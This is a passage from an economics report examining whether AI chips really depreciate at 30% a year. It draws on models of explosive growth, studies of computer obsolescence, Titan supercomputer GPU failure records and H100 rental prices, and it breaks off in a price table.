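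Purchases could level off because the largest buyers are running short of cash. Four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Fitzgerald calculates that the combined twelve-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected in June that spending by these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that those five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so growth in the total stock depends largely on their budgets.

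They can also borrow. The IMF cites a Morgan Stanley estimate from July 2025 that the large cloud companies will pay for $1.4 trillion of the $2.9 trillion cost of data centres through 2028 from their own cash, with lenders and outside investors supplying the rest. For now the companies plan to spend more, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend a trillion dollars in 2027. But their spending already exceeds the cash coming in, so it cannot grow 84% a year for long unless AI brings in much more revenue.

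Brightman suspects the revenue may come too late. Businesses often need years to reorganise around a new technology before they become more productive. If AI hardware earns most of its return in three years, customers may not be able to pay its full cost in time.

### Gross and net output

An economy that spends most of its investment on replacing old chips could still report high output. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year, including investment goods. A new chip counts in full whether it goes into an empty rack or replaces an old chip, because making it takes the same work. Net domestic product (NDP) subtracts depreciation from GDP, so it measures how much people could consume without running down their capital.

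Suppose an economy produces $60 billion of consumer goods and $40 billion of chips in a year, while its existing chips lose $30 billion in value. GDP is $100 billion and NDP is $70 billion. If the chips lost $40 billion instead, GDP would still be $100 billion, but NDP would be $60 billion and the value of the capital stock would not grow.

Growth models usually describe gross output, as does Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Their model also implies how far net output would fall below gross output. Output is X times the capital stock and depreciation is δ times the stock, so depreciation takes δ ÷ X of output. With their X of 1.51 and a δ of 30% on all capital, depreciation would take 20% of output, compared with 17.5% in the US economy of 2019 at a depreciation rate of 5%. A sixfold increase in the depreciation rate would therefore leave net output at about the same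 share of gross output, because each dollar of capital would produce five times as much.

This reassuring result depends on X being high. If X were 0.51, as in the least favourable case earlier, depreciation at 30% would take 59% of output. In steady growth, GDP and NDP rise at the same rate in both cases. But during a shift towards more short-lived capital, GDP can grow noticeably faster than what people can afford to consume.

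Buying imported computing hardware does not itself add to a country's GDP, but the hardware's later depreciation still lowers the country's NDP. When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, for example, US investment rises, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to US growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points. Both figures are contributions to GDP, so they leave out the equipment's depreciation.

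### Cheaper replacements

The main reply to the treadmill argument is that replacement gets cheaper, because the better chips that make old hardware obsolete also provide the same computing power at a lower price.

If a computing stock that cost $100 billion actually loses 30% of its capacity every year, keeping capacity constant costs $30 billion a year at constant prices. If the same money buys 32% more computing each year, as in the price trend used earlier, that cost falls by about 24% a year.

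| Year | Replacement at constant prices | Replacement at falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 billion | $22.7 billion |
| 2 | $30 billion | $17.2 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 4 | $30 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 5 | $30 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Total | $150 billion | $70 billion |

If the trend continued indefinitely, all future replacements together would cost about $94 billion, less than the original stock.

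Falling prices also reduce the replacement burden in the industry that levelled off. If it keeps its yearly spending constant in dollars from the third year on, it can buy 32% more computing each year. Replacement then takes 46% of purchases in the sixth year instead of 80%, and the stock still grows by 35%. Replacement's share is much higher than during the boom, but it settles at about 48%.

Both examples assume that the whole 30% is lost capacity, but Brightman's argument concerns lost value, for which the reply is stronger. Suppose that 5% of the chips in a $100 billion stock break in a year and that the price of computing falls by 24%. The stock is then worth $72 billion. Spending $28 billion restores its value to $100 billion, so by Brightman's method all of this spending is maintenance and net investment is zero. But at the new prices, $28 billion buys as much computing as $37 billion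 did a year earlier. Together with the chips that still work, this gives the owner 32% more computing capacity than at the start of the year.

Brightman accepts that capital spending increases computing faster than it increases the value of capital, a distinction he draws under the heading "Compute Is Not Capital". Investors care about the value of their capital, but computing matters more for growth, because a digital worker needs a certain number of calculations whatever they cost. The spending he calls churn can therefore still pay for a larger digital workforce.

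The reply works less well where electricity is scarce, because obsolescence then does remove working capacity. Brightman describes a data centre that already uses all of its 50 megawatts. If new chips do twice as much per watt, its owner can double the centre's computing only by replacing every old chip. An owner with spare power could keep the old chips and get the same increase with half as many new ones. Brightman reports that a new grid connection takes five to seven years in many regions, and the IMF gives a range of two to seven years.

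Competition could also make replacement unprofitable, even if it is cheap. Each company has to keep buying newer hardware to keep up with its rivals, who can use the same hardware to cut their prices. Brightman compares this with the telecom companies of the late 1990s, which all laid fibre-optic cable at once and then saw prices collapse. He expects AI spending to build lasting capital only if demand outpaces obsolescence, prices cover the full cost, power becomes easier to get and competition eases.

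Most of these conditions concern profits. Low prices hurt the owners of computing hardware but help everyone who uses it, and Brightman himself thinks the wider economy may become much more productive. But poor returns would slow growth if they led investors to stop expanding the stock of hardware. A higher saving rate would not help much in that case, because people would have little reason to put the extra money into chips.

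## The case that an outdated chip is not lost capacity

Personal computers of the 1990s lost about two thirds of their price within two years, although they could still do the same calculations as when new. In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004) compared new and second-hand prices for 1,170 Compaq and Gateway models to find out why. Most of the loss came from the falling price of new computers of the same quality. The next largest part came from a computer's speed, memory, disk and processor falling behind those of newer models. Apart from a one-off drop at the first sale, age itself explained almost none of the loss.

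An AI chip loses value for similar reasons, but an accumulation equation that counts calculations should subtract only physical loss. A 30% depreciation rate that mostly reflects falling prices would therefore be far too high for the equation.

### Counting machines by the work they do

Economists faced this problem long before AI. Robert Solow's best-known growth model assumes that technology improves old and new equipment alike. In 1960 he objected to his own assumption, because many innovations raise output only once they are "embodied in new kinds of durable equipment". Economists call this embodied technical change, and benefiting from it requires buying the new equipment.

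Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, write the accumulation equation of Solow's 1960 model as

dk/dt = i × q − δk

Here i is investment, q is the amount of new capital that one unit of output buys, and δ is physical depreciation alone. If capital is measured in calculations, q is hardware efficiency H, and the equation is the one in *GATE*.

The stock k is measured in efficiency units, so each machine counts for the work it can do. A better chip adds more to the stock when a company buys it, and older chips keep their original count until they break. Solow's stock is therefore the sum of all past purchases, each multiplied by the q of its year and by the share that has survived.

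The price of an old machine falls in this model too. In a competitive market a unit of capital costs 1/q, so when q rises, every existing unit becomes cheaper. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that the price of American equipment fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods after the Second World War. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, concluded that this kind of progress accounts for most US growth. Old equipment lost value throughout those decades because new equipment kept making the economy more productive.

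### Official computer statistics and the 30% rate

US statisticians have adjusted computer investment for quality since 1985, so a more capable computer counts as more investment. Whelan, in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002), explains that a depreciation rate based on ordinary second-hand prices would then "double-count the effect of quality improvements". The statisticians avoided this by using rates based on comparing old and new machines of equal quality.

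Yet even these adjusted rates were high, at 30% a year for mainframes, 28% for storage devices and 27% for terminals. Whelan doubted that the machines wore out so fast. The studies behind the rates covered IBM equipment, which came with contracts for IBM to repair or replace anything that broke, so the buyers should have seen no physical loss.

His explanation was that owners retire working computers that no longer earn enough to cover their support costs. Buyers expect this, so the price falls faster as retirement approaches, even if the computer works as well as ever.

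When Whelan fitted a model with such retirements to the data, the best estimate of physical loss was zero for mainframes and terminals, 6% a year for storage devices and 35% for printers. In 1997, the productive stocks, which count what the machines could do, were larger than the official stocks by 24% for storage devices and 72% for mainframes. The two measures grew at almost the same rate in the 1990s, but because the productive stocks were larger, the estimated contribution of computers to growth in 1996–1998 rose from 0.57 to 0.82 percentage points a year.

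### Obsolescence as a cost of ownership

Obsolescence still matters to anyone deciding whether to buy a chip. The user cost of capital is what it costs to own a piece of capital for a year:

user cost = price × (interest rate + physical loss + expected price decline)

The $30,000 chip from the earlier example loses an average of $8,400 in value in the first year, because 5% of chips break and the price of the rest falls by 24%. At an interest rate of 7%, the owner also gives up $2,100 that the money could have earned elsewhere. The user cost is therefore $10,500, or 35% of the price. (Adding the three rates gives 36%, because it also counts the price decline on broken chips.) If chips did not improve, the user cost would be only $3,600.

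So obsolescence almost triples the yearly cost of owning the chip without reducing the stock of computing capacity. It can still slow growth by making chips a poor investment, because a chip's revenue has to cover its user cost as well as its electricity. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a dollar spent on digital workers yields $1.51 a year, more than four times the 35 cents the owner needs. Investors would lose money if digital workers cost ten times as much and a dollar yielded only 30 cents.

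### Does *GATE* count obsolescence twice?

In *GATE*, hardware efficiency improves through research:

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ(H)

R is yearly spending on hardware research, which starts at $100 billion. θ is a constant that makes H grow at a continuously compounded rate of 27.5% a year at the start, which comes to 32% over a full year, the same pace as the price trend used so far. With the default values of λ and φ, doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10%, while each doubling of H slows it by about 5%. Λ falls from 1 to 0 as H approaches a physical maximum, which is 100,000 times its starting level by default.

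The stock equation adds I × H and subtracts δQ. As in Solow's model, the rise in H already accounts for new chips being better. If δ also marks down old chips for being worse than new ones, the equation counts the same difference twice.

Suppose that no chips ever break and δ is 27.5%, all of it obsolescence. After a year, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much computing as before, and the equation includes this gain. But it also reduces the computing bought a year earlier to 0.76 of its original amount, so a dollar of new chips appears to provide 1.74 times as much computing as a dollar of year-old chips, when the true ratio is 1.32. After three years, the true ratio is 2.3, but the equation gives 5.2.

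*GATE* explains its 30% depreciation rate in two ways, and only the first makes this mistake. The main text attributes the rate to both physical degradation and obsolescence. If so, most of it is a double count, because H grows at 27.5% and only 2.5 percentage points would remain for chips that break. The appendix derives the rate from chip failures in one supercomputer, with no allowance for obsolescence. A stock of calculations should depreciate at the rate chips fail, so the main text's explanation is wrong, and the 30% is right only if chips really fail that often.

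A constant δ would also measure obsolescence poorly, because obsolescence depends on how fast new chips improve. In the model, new chips stop improving as H nears its maximum, so old ones stop becoming obsolete, but the equation would still subtract 30% a year. Geske and colleagues also expected slower technical progress to reduce the depreciation of used computers.

If purchases of computing grow at a steady rate g, compounded continuously, the stock settles at purchases ÷ (g + δ), so a lower δ makes the stock larger but doesn't change its eventual growth rate. When purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock is 26% larger with a δ of 5% than with a δ of 30%. When spending is constant in dollars and purchases grow only because H does, it is 77% larger.

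The effect on cost can be greater, because *GATE* makes fast expansion expensive. If buyers add a fraction u of the existing stock in a year, each unit costs the ordinary price multiplied by

((1 + a × u)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × u)

where a is 2 years and χ is 4 by default. To make the stock grow by 30% a year, buyers have to add 35% of it if δ is 5%, at 2.6 times the ordinary price. If δ is 30%, they have to add 60%, at 4.7 times the ordinary price. The total bill is about three times as high.

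That tripling is probably an exaggeration. The world's computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same formula with a δ of 30% would put the price of new hardware at about 15 times its ordinary level. Prices have not risen anywhere near that much, and Epoch AI's price for an H100 was lower in 2025 than the $30,000 in *GATE*.

Software improvements counteract hardware losses because they also make old chips more productive. In the model, software efficiency, S, initially grows at 70% a year. Even with a 30% loss rate, a stock of chips with no additions would do the equivalent of 49% more computing after the first year, or 92% more with a 5% loss rate.

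### Cheaper chips in the digital-worker model

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation has a different problem. It holds the cost per digital worker, c, constant, so no better chips arrive to make old ones obsolete. A 30% loss must then mean that 30% of the digital workers stop working each year. If part of that 30% represents obsolescence, the calculation includes the loss from better chips but omits the gain.

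The size of the omitted gain follows from the growth formula. Let δ be physical loss alone, and let c fall at a yearly rate π. Three things then change the value of all capital, W:

- investment adds sXW
- physical loss subtracts δW
- the falling price of digital workers subtracts 0.7πW, because they make up 70% of W

But X, the output per dollar of capital, is proportional to 1 ÷ c^0.7, so it rises at a rate of 0.7π. Output is X times W, and its growth rate is

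g = (sX − δ − 0.7π) + 0.7π = sX − δ

Assuming investors keep 70% of their capital in digital workers as prices fall, the loss and the gain cancel exactly. The original formula is therefore correct if δ contains only physical loss. Because X keeps rising, growth speeds up over time.

With a saving rate of 20%, a physical loss of 5% on all capital, and c halving every 2.5 years, the different treatments give these results:

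| Treatment of falling chip prices | Yearly growth of output |
|---|---|
| Prices constant, no obsolescence | 25% |
| Obsolescence included, gain omitted | 6% |
| Both included, at the start | 25% |
| Both included, after c has halved once | 44% |

The required saving rate changes just as much. Even if all capital really loses 30% a year, one halving of c raises X from 1.51 to 2.46 and lowers the saving rate needed for explosive growth from about 40% to about 24%. With constant prices and a 5% annual loss, the required rate is almost the same, at 23%.

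The gain is smaller if a digital worker needs more than computing. In the earlier example of a worker with $21,000 of robotics and a $15,000 computer, halving the price of computing lowers the total cost by only 21%. The required saving rate at 30% depreciation then falls from 73% to 62%.

### How much growth better machines have brought

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much the US economy has gained from machines that keep improving. They treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. A firm switches a task to machines when machines cost the same as people, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines improve faster than people do.

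Jones and Tonetti find that the productivity of machines has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950, essentially none of the growth in US productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) up to 2023 would have happened. When an improvement comes with new machines, as hardware efficiency does, it makes old machines obsolete at a matching rate. An improvement that reaches every machine, such as better software, raises productivity without making old ones obsolete. Jones and Tonetti note this distinction but set it aside because it does not affect their results.

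Their study also gives a reason to expect limited gains from cheap computing: tasks depend on one another, and the ones still done by people hold back the rest. Computing has grown enormously since 2000, yet information technology's share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. In their simulation, faster automation raises output by only 4% by 2040. They call the paper very preliminary, and their measure of past automation comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines performed. But the digital-worker model avoids the bottleneck only by assuming that AI can do every task.

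### When owners switch off a working chip

The strongest reply to this argument is that obsolescence can cause physical loss. If better chips lead owners to switch off old ones that still work, the stock loses the calculations those chips could perform. *The replacement problem* (Cooley, Greenwood and Yorukoglu) presents a growth model in which owners decide when to replace an old technology, and depreciation is "an economic, not a physical, concept".

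An owner with enough power and space for every chip runs each one as long as the value of its computing exceeds its running cost.

At the power use and price given earlier, electricity for an H100 costs about $1,400 a year. To cover this and its user cost of $10,500, a new $30,000 chip has to earn about $11,900 in its first year. If the value of computing then falls by 24% a year, the chip's annual earnings drop to $5,200 after three years, $3,000 after five and $1,300 after eight. It stops covering its electricity costs after just under eight years. If staff, space and repairs raise the running cost to $3,000 a year, and first-year earnings are $13,500 to cover the increase, the owner switches the chip off after about five and a half years.

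Whelan's retirement formula gives similar results. It sets the support cost as a share of the purchase price and also requires the machine to earn back its price before it retires. With his interest rate of 6.75%, no breakdowns and the current pace of chip improvement, a machine with a support cost of 5% a year retires after about eight years. At the 17% he estimated for mainframes, it retires after about five.

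Growth could itself lead owners to retire chips sooner by making staff, land and electricity more expensive. Diewert (2013) argues that the traditional way of adding up capital leaves out the effects of rising real wages. In an economy growing by 30% a year, these effects could be large wherever people still look after the machines.

#### A fixed power supply

The rule changes if a data centre already uses all the power it can get. An old chip then takes up power that a new chip could use, so covering its electricity bill is not enough to justify keeping it.

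Let v be the yearly value of the computing that one old chip does, and u the yearly user cost of new hardware that does the same amount. If new chips do m times as much per watt, removing one old chip makes room for m times its computing. The electricity bill is the same either way, so the owner gains by replacing the old chip when

m × (v − u) > v, or v > u × m ÷ (m − 1)

In Brightman's example of a full data centre, new chips do twice as much computing per watt as old ones. At the GB300's price per unit of performance, hardware that matches one H100 costs about $11,300. With a user cost of 35% a year, u is about $4,000. Replacement then pays once the H100's computing is worth more than twice that, or $8,000 a year, which is about 91 cents an hour if the chip runs all the time.

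| Value of the H100's computing | Earnings if the owner keeps it | Earnings if new chips take its power |
|---|---|---|
| $4,700 a year | $4,700 | $1,400 |
| $8,000 a year | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $10,000 a year | $10,000 | $12,000 |

(The last two columns are before electricity, and the last is after the user cost of the new chips.)

Where companies can easily get more power, competition should push the value of computing down towards the cost of providing it on new chips, about $4,700 here including electricity, and the old chip stays in use. Where nobody can add power, the value of computing can remain above $8,000, and the owner removes the old chip even though it still works perfectly.

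The site then loses one unit of computing for every two it adds, so replacement takes up half of the new computing. The site's capacity can grow only as fast as computing per watt improves. More saving would not change this unless it paid for power stations, grid connections or research into more efficient chips. An owner can sell the old chip to someone with spare power, and the world then keeps the computing that the site loses.

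*GATE* has no limit of this kind at today's scale. It caps usable computing because of waste heat, but the default cap is about 400 million times what 15 million H100s can do. In principle, a higher δ could stand in for chips that owners remove because power is scarce, but δ would then have to depend on the power supply instead of being fixed at 30%.

#### Power in 2026

Both cases exist in 2026. Brightman and the IMF both report waits for grid connections, often of several years, so the owner of a full data centre may have a fixed power supply for much of a chip's life.

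Worldwide, the case with room to expand seems closer to the truth. Replacing every old chip with one that does twice as much per watt would at most double the world's computing capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Unless efficiency improved much faster than that, most new chips must have used additional power capacity rather than replaced old chips. However, the estimate counts chips sold, and some of those may not have power yet.

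Old chips can also become less useful without anyone switching them off. Geske and colleagues point out that a working computer loses productivity when it cannot run new software or exchange data with newer machines. They found that a computer whose processor was two generations behind had lost almost half its value, even after allowing for falling prices. AI chips may have a similar problem if new models need more memory or faster connections than old chips have. In the benchmark described earlier, a GB300 ran about 41 times as many coding agents as an H200. Counting the calculations old chips can do will overstate their contribution if the best digital workers hardly run on them.

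#### How much computing retirement removes

Even when owners retire chips early, the loss is usually well below 30% of the stock. Retiring chips come from the smaller purchases of earlier years, and each of them does less than a new one. If purchases of computing grow at a continuous rate g and every chip runs for exactly T years, the share of the stock that retires each year is

g ÷ (e^(gT) − 1)

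| Age at retirement | Purchases grow 2.5-fold a year | Purchases grow 32% a year | Purchases constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 21% | 33% |
| 5 years | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| 8 years | under 0.1% | 3% | 13% |

These figures exclude breakdowns. The middle column describes an industry that spends the same amount of money every year while hardware improves at its usual pace. If its chips run for five years and another 5% of them break each year, the stock loses roughly 14% a year. Retirement alone removes 30% a year only if owners switch off chips after about three years and purchases of computing have almost stopped growing.

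## How often chips break, and where the 30% figure comes from

The 30% depreciation rate in *GATE* comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to the appendix, which cites a study of the machine, its chips lasted around 2.8 years on average "before experiencing failures". Inverting that figure gives a failure rate of about 0.3 a year. (The exact result is 0.36.)

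*GATE* uses a default depreciation rate of 6.5% for ordinary capital and lets users choose anything from 0.3% to 20%. It gives a rate of 30% for compute, with no range.

In Titan's records, the original cards failed at roughly 6% a year, far below 30%. Many of those failures came from one manufacturing defect, and the replacement cards failed far less often.

### The corroding resistors

Titan went into service in late 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X chips, each on its own card in its own node (one of the small computers that make up Titan). Few supercomputers had relied on such chips before. The programme's director recalls that people thought this "a risky choice" in HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019).

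Titan at first had about one chip failure a week, fewer than the one a day that projections had allowed for, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. With 18,688 chips, that is about 0.3% a year.

Failures on Titan began to increase in July 2015. In the first two months of 2016, a serious type of memory error stopped 47 jobs, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day. A full year at that pace would have affected 23% of the machine, which is still below the rate that *GATE* applies every year.

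The cards failed because of a resistor, not the processor. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the cards used a type of resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. This could happen to any card that was powered on, even an idle one, and the only remedy was to replace the card.

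Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by then, so Oak Ridge could not replace every card. By July 2017 it had replaced 9,500, about half the cards in the machine. Nvidia chose them with a model that used each card's age, position and heat exposure to predict which would fail next. When failures peaked, the model was more than 90% accurate.

Heat made a large difference to how long cards lasted. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found that cards at the bottom of a cabinet, where the air was cooler, tended to last longer than those at the top. Cards in rows near a wall tended to fail sooner than those near open space. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* also links failures to heavier use. This fits with heat as the main influence, since busy cards were hotter, while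 corrosion could also happen in idle cards.

So a failure rate from one machine depends on its cooling as well as its chips. Today's AI chips use several times as much power as Titan's did, but their owners also cool them differently, and we can't tell from Titan's records whether the power or the cooling matters more.

### Why the average age at failure is misleading

Oak Ridge switched Titan off in August 2019, and most of its cards had never failed. Statisticians call the lifetimes of these cards censored, because a card still working after six years lasted at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer it would have run.

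Leaving out the censored cards makes hardware look much less durable than it is. Suppose an owner watches ten chips for five years. One fails after two years, another after four, and the other eight keep working. The two that failed lasted three years on average, and inverting this gives a failure rate of 33% a year. But the ten chips together ran for 46 years (2 + 4 + 8 × 5), and in that time only two failed. The correct estimate is

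failure rate = number of failures ÷ total years in service = 2 ÷ 46, or about 4% a year

The average age at failure is a poor measure of how often chips fail. If failures are rare and equally likely at any age, they are spread almost evenly over the observation period, so the average age at failure is about half the length of that period. The next table shows this for a group of chips that start running together and run for six years.

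| True yearly failure rate | Average age of the chips that fail | Rate from inverting that age |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97 years | 34% |
| 5% | 2.85 years | 35% |
| 10% | 2.70 years | 37% |
| 30% | 2.15 years | 47% |

Over six years, this method gives an annual failure rate of at least 33%, no matter how reliable the chips are. If 30% of the chips failed each year, their average age at failure would be well below 2.8 years.

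Titan's failures were not equally likely at every age, so the table does not give their true rate. But *GATE*'s wording suggests that its 2.8-year figure is the average life of only the chips that failed, and the number of failures confirms that it cannot be the average for all chips. *GATE* cites *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which covers more than 100,000 years of combined chip life. A failure rate of 30% a year would have meant 30,000 failures in that time, about as many as the cards Titan ever had.

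(The description that accompanies Ostrouchov and colleagues' data gives the total as 100,000 hours, which must be a slip. Titan's 18,688 chips would have passed that total in six hours, and in six years they ran for about 112,000 years.)

*GATE* also states that the chips installed in 2017 lasted much longer, "often beyond 3 years". This is impossible because a card installed on the first day of 2017 was only two years and seven months old when Titan closed. Cards installed early in 2016 could have reached three years. The age of a card that still works is only a minimum estimate of its lifespan.

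### Counting Titan's failures again

Min and colleagues divide the cards into an old batch, installed before 2016, and a new batch. They analyse only the old batch, because the two batches failed for different reasons and too few of the new cards failed. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) leaves out the new batch for similar reasons.

The old batch had 19,319 cards. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the computer, for a total of 4,220, or 22%. The other 15,099 are censored. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the same counts and includes only the first failure of each card, because one failure can trigger others.

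Dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 years of service gives a rate of about 4% a year. This is a low estimate for the old batch, because the years of service appear to include the new batch. If the roughly 11,000 new cards ran for two and a half years on average, the old cards account for about 73,000 of the 100,000 years, and their failure rate was about 6%. Even if every new card had started on the first day of 2016, the rate for the old ones would be only 7%.

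The early replacements are a more serious problem. Titan's owners had replaced 9,500 cards by July 2017, but only 4,220 old cards failed during the machine's whole life. So at least 5,280 of the replaced cards had no recorded failure, and the analysis presumably treats them as censored. The usual methods assume that censored cards are no more likely to fail than the others, but Nvidia had picked these cards because they were the most likely to fail.

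If the cards replaced early had all stayed in the machine, the failure rate would have been higher. But adding all 9,500 replacements to the 4,220 failures, which counts many cards twice, still gives only 14% a year for the machine as a whole, so no reasonable way of counting the early replacements brings the rate to 30%.

The new cards did much better. Min and colleagues report that most of the 200 cabinet positions had no failures among these cards. If failures were scattered at random over the cabinets, this implies that fewer than about 140 of the new cards failed, or less than about 0.5% a year over some 27,000 years of combined service. The true rate could be higher if the failures were concentrated in the hottest cabinets, but it was probably still very low.

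But these cards were young, and the old ones had also been very reliable at that age. Min and colleagues found that failures in the old batch peaked at about three and a half years, an age few of the new cards reached. The new cards' record therefore shows that chips can run for two or three years with hardly any failures, but not how these cards would have held up after that.

A constant depreciation rate describes this history poorly, because Titan lost almost no cards in its first two and a half years and then a large number within about 18 months.

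### Errors, interrupted jobs and broken cards

Published figures on chip reliability often count errors or interruptions rather than broken chips. An error is a fault that the chip or the system records, and many chips recover from one. An interruption is a stopped job, whether or not anything has broken. Only a card that cannot return to service reduces the compute stock.

Because healthy cards can also have the memory errors that marked Titan's failing ones, staff removed a card only after it had several such errors. They then installed another card and returned the node to service, so the defect usually took a node offline only temporarily.

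The records of interrupted jobs are even less informative about broken hardware. Wang and colleagues report that the share of Titan's jobs that failed fell from 19% in 2015 to 14% in 2016, even though the defect was at its worst in 2016. Almost 293,000 jobs failed from April to December 2015. The memory errors that signalled a failing card accounted for at most 58 of these failures, because only 58 such errors occurred in all of 2015.

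Large jobs are interrupted often even if each chip is reliable, because one failure can stop a job that runs on thousands of chips. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified picture of Titan after the replacements, in which one of the 9,500 new cards and five of the 9,188 old ones fail each day.

| Cards | Yearly failure rate | Mean time to failure of one card | Mean time between failures in a job on 4,000 cards |
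|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 5 years | 11 hours |
| New | 4% | 26 years | 57 hours |

The old cards would have lasted five years on average, even though the job failed twice a day, so the job's failure rate alone could make them seem less reliable than they were.

Both of these failure rates are probably higher than the rate at which cards failed permanently. At five failures a day, the old batch would have had about 3,800 between July 2017 and Titan's closure, which leaves only about 400 for all the years before, including the peak. Either the rate soon fell, or the daily count included cards that recovered.

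### Newer chips

The best-known figures for a current type of AI chip come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory.

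If each of these 220 interruptions had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The actual loss was probably smaller, since a restart or repair can bring some chips back. But 54 days is too short to reveal a defect that takes years to develop, like the one in Titan, which would have seemed very reliable over any 54 days of its first two years.

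*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines errors on the A100 and H100 chips of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The study had no exact recovery times, so it used how long each error persisted instead. In total, the errors took away 320 chip-hours of useful computing, equal to about 13 days of work by one chip. The longest-lasting 5% of errors caused 91% of that loss.

This measures lost time rather than lost chips, and it leaves out some of the disruption. Resetting one chip can take up to 48 hours on Delta, because staff may have to wait for other jobs on the same node to finish before restarting the node. Such downtime slightly lowers the output of a stock of chips, as any maintenance does, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips.

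Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024. If 30% of them had failed every year, the laboratory would have needed nearly 50,000 replacements in six years. The blogger Sean Goedecke looked for signs of a mass replacement and found none. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory doesn't have to announce every purchase of spare parts, but an order of that size would have been hard to miss. Goedecke also mentions an anonymous commenter whose university cluster had lost fewer than 20% of its chips in six years, or less than 4% a year.

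The main claim on the other side is also an anecdote. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes someone who claims to be an AI architect at Alphabet as saying that data-centre chips that are busy 60 to 70% of the time last one or two years, and three at most. The outlet could not verify the speaker's identity, but found the claim plausible because the chips are under such heavy load.

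If no chip lasted more than three years, more than a third would have to fail each year on average. Meta's chips were training a large model almost continuously, yet even the highest estimate from its figures is about 9% a year, roughly a quarter of that rate. At 9%, 75% of the chips would still work after three years. The anecdote could be right only if failures rise sharply in the second and third years, and neither Titan's first years nor Summit's history suggests that this is normal.

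| Chips | What the figure counts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, first two years | All chip failures | 0.3% |
| Titan, worst period | Nodes lost, including those soon repaired | 23% |
| Titan, old batch over its whole life | First failure of each card | about 6% |
| Titan, new batch | First failure of each card | probably about 0.5% |
| University cluster | Failed chips, from an anonymous comment | under 4% |
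| Meta's H100s | Interruptions blamed on chips or their memory | 9% |

An ideal study of physical loss would follow a large group of current chips for several years and count only those that nobody could repair. None of these figures comes from such a study, but all the rates for longer periods are below 10%. A rate of about 5% a year, as in this report's earlier examples, seems reasonable for ordinary breakdowns, and 10% is a cautious choice.

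A serious defect could push the rate much higher for a time. Titan's cards all had the same design, so the same part failed on thousands of them within a short period. Many of the world's AI chips also share a few designs, and a similar flaw in one design could disable a noticeable part of the compute stock at once. Replacing the failed chips quickly would be hard if the manufacturer no longer made the part, as with Titan, though most owners would probably buy newer chips instead. A sudden loss would set growth back once, whereas a permanently high δ slows it every year.

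In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, explosive growth requires a saving rate of 23 to 25% of output if compute depreciates by 4 to 9% a year and other capital by 5%, compared with 34% if compute depreciates by 30%.

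## What rental prices, resale prices and retirements show

If only about 5% of AI chips break each year, most of a 30% depreciation rate would have to come from obsolescence, which should show up in market prices. By one measure, H100 rents did fall about 30% a year. But the rent on one-year contracts was the same in March 2026 as almost two years earlier, and estimates of resale prices for used chips can differ by a factor of two.

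### What an hour of an H100 costs

Nvidia's H100 became generally available in 2023. In the middle of that year, Amazon often listed machines with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour, or $7.50 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs.

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a longer series. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a composite of posted prices and contract surveys that gives the largest cloud companies the most weight. The firm also reports prices for one-year contracts and for on-demand rental, which customers can stop at any time.

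| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
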